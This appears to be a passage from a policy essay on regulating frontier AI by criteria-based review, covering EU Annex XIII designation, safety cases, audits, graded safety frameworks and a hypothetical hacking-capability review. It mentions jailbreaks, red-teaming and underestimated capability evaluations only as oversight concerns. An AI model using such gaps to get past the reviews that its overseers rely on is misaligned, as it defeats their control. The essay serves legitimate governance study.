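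The trigger can also be inconsistent, because institutions largely apply it to themselves. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a survey on the 2014 rules in which 28 of 54 respondents at government institutions said their workplace did dual-use research of concern, compared with 5 of 29 at commercial ones. Respondents at institutions with larger biosafety teams were also more likely to say yes. This may be because institutions that do risky work hire more safety staff, or because larger teams identify more of the research that qualifies.

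Political pressure can also affect this kind of review. After the 2025 order, NIH leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute for projects that might fall under the new definition. The staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH suspended more than 40 grants. According to the health campaigners Treatment Action Group, at least 22 were for tuberculosis research, and Memoli flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

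Memoli had asked for potential cases, so he could argue that the staff had overstepped. But the criteria didn't change, and the outcome depended on who got to apply them. A fixed number can also come under pressure, as the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium does, but a change to it is visible. Review bodies can make pressure harder to hide by publishing their reasons, including dissents.

### Models below the compute line

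Jackson and colleagues consider the US dual-use research rules the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for abilities that could enable mass harm. Given the record of those rules, AI regulators are unlikely to find it easy to set similar thresholds.

The European Union already has a version of this kind of review. The Commission can place a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it has to consider:

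- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks
- its reach in the European market
- the number of registered users

Of the criteria, only market reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

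The Act includes all five steps of a review, but it doesn't specify how the Commission should weigh the evidence. For example, a developer might distil a larger model into one that has few parameters, little training compute and 2,000 users, but is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. One item on the list would strongly favour designation, and several would weigh against it. A sensible reviewer would probably designate the model, but its provider could cite the other items to contest the decision.

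The Commission also has to find out about such a model, but only providers of models above the compute threshold must notify the Commission.

### Safety cases

The developer has to make the safety case, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The paper describes three main arguments a frontier AI developer can make: that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

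Safety cases suit a changing technology because the developer can write a different argument for each model. But the people who write the case want a particular answer. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed serious fire hazards. The people involved had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

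In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They want safety cases to include "defeaters", which are specific doubts about any step in the argument. A case's authors must refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. Someone can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

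They would also ask of every piece of evidence how much it adds to what reviewers already believed, and whether it fits the opposite claim just as well. Suppose reviewers think there is a 50% chance that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. The model then fails a test. A model without the ability always fails, but one that has it also fails 80% of the time, because the evaluators used poor software:

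chance that it lacks the ability = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

The test has told them almost nothing. If better elicitation means that a capable model fails only 10% of the time:

chance that it lacks the ability = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

A safety case that reports only the failure looks the same whether the figure is 80% or 10%. Reviewers have to ask for the figure, and often nobody will know it.

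Bloomfield and Rushby doubt the evidence AI developers can currently offer. Engineers who certify aircraft software know how it works, but AI evaluators rely on external tests such as red-teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence. They suggest adding separate, simpler systems to check what the AI does, because those are easier to verify. When a model's future uses are unknown, they suggest that developers work through a range of representative applications in detail.

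They also say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check it properly against its safety requirements. In their account, the failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI reviewers only checked whether a company had followed its own safety framework, they would be checking for the kind of failure that has caused the fewest problems in aviation.

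### Auditors, and inspectors with a desk on site

California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to get an independent audit every year, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the law that followed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

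A mandatory audit can fail to cover the systems it was meant for if companies decide whether they need one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't tell because the law gives employers so much discretion to decide whether it applies to them.

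Auditors also need independence from the company that pays them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other work auditors could do for companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors of public companies.

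The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at reactor sites, usually two or more per site, and moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. They work for the government and can enter the control room unannounced.

METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic is a step in that direction. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and calls its review the first external one of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Apollo Research, by contrast, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

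Evaluators need the company's permission for this kind of access. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence before publication, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies have real secrets to protect, but evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. A government could give evaluators a legal right of entry, pay them from a levy on the industry, and let them show confidential evidence to a regulator.

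### Twelve frameworks, graded

In what amounts to a criteria-based review, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, with a firm promise scoring higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

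| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
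| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so the low scores aren't only due to the difficulty of the subject. Governance has the most room for improvement, probably because companies can borrow it from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which banks have long done. The best-practice score for analysing risks is much lower, at 39%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

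All 12 scored 10% or less on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, which are comparable to the sensor that Boeing's designers overlooked.

The grades measure what companies wrote down, not what they do or whether it works. A company could score well for having a capability threshold that is far too high. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The grades are also becoming outdated, since the study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

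Graders disagree about AI companies much as reviewers disagree about grants. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Much of the difference arises because AI Lab Watch looked at more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. Any official reviewer could do the same, except for confidential material.

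### What reviewers can and can't make up for

Reviewers can consider facts that don't fit on a single scale, such as the result of a laboratory trial, the hours it took to find a jailbreak and a plan to publish the weights. They can also apply the same question to a model that nobody had imagined when the criteria were written, as was done with Novichok under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Criteria-based review of an AI system is limited by the available evidence. If evaluators missed an ability, the case file will omit it too, and review by an expert panel may make a weak test look more convincing than it is. The panel can still order another test, an option that a fixed threshold doesn't provide.

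The convention's test of purpose transfers better to customers than to models. Developers intend a general-purpose model for almost any use, so the test rules out little. But if a water company asks for unrestricted hacking functions to test its own network, the developer can check whether its use is consistent with that purpose. Probing 3,000 networks abroad would be inconsistent with it, just as holding 500 kg of sarin would be inconsistent with the purpose of a mask laboratory. OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use such a test alongside the driving licence.

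Reviews also take time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold during a 90-day review. A developer that releases a model every two months would finish the next one before reviewers had decided on the last. Reviewers could examine only the changes since the previous model, but small changes can add up to a large one, so reviewers would occasionally need to assess the whole model from scratch.

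Criteria-based review also requires many experts. Suppose a thorough review takes eight experts 60 working days each, or 480 days in total, and an expert works 220 days a year. To review 200 new models a year, the regulator would need about 436 full-time experts. Most people with the right skills already work for the companies under review or hope to. In practice, the regulator would have to review far fewer models, which makes numerical thresholds useful again as a way to choose which ones.

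### One model, four layers

In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 general-purpose models, and 40 of them exceed the European compute threshold. One of the 40 used 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold, so it goes on to testing after this first filter.

The regulator's capability threshold is a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Evaluators measure this model at 6 hours, so it would pass comfortably if the threshold were the only criterion.

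A tenfold safety margin puts the warning line at 4 hours, so the model goes to review after all. Its developer submits a safety case that says it can't carry out a serious attack, with the test logs, the amount spent on elicitation, the results of attempts to break its safeguards and a plan for who will have access. The reviewers ask a second team to write the counter-case. That team notices that the evaluators tried only one scaffold, builds another and measures 15 hours:

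40 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7, or 2.7 doublings from the threshold

40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7, or 1.4 doublings from the threshold

At one doubling every four months, the developer's next models would reach the threshold in less than six months rather than eleven. The reviewers approve the model for five months, provided the developer keeps the weights private, limits the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers, and returns to the reviewers if anyone finds a universal jailbreak or a new tool raises the 15 hours by more than half.

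In the third month, someone posts a universal jailbreak. The developer fixes it within a day, and the reviewers reopen only the part of the case that depended on the safeguards. They let vetted customers keep their access but require the developer to double the time it spends attacking its own safeguards before the approval can be renewed.

If ten of the 40 tested models are above the warning line, the regulator needs about 22 full-time experts to review them. It could also copy the audits in the American biology policy and review a random one in ten of the other 30 models. Those three extra reviews would raise the total to about 28 experts, and they might find a danger that the hacking test was not designed to detect.

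Another company distils a similar ability into a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. The model falls below the compute filter's threshold, so nobody tests it. Only a designation like the one in Annex XIII would bring it under review, and somebody would first have to notice what the model can do and tell the Commission.
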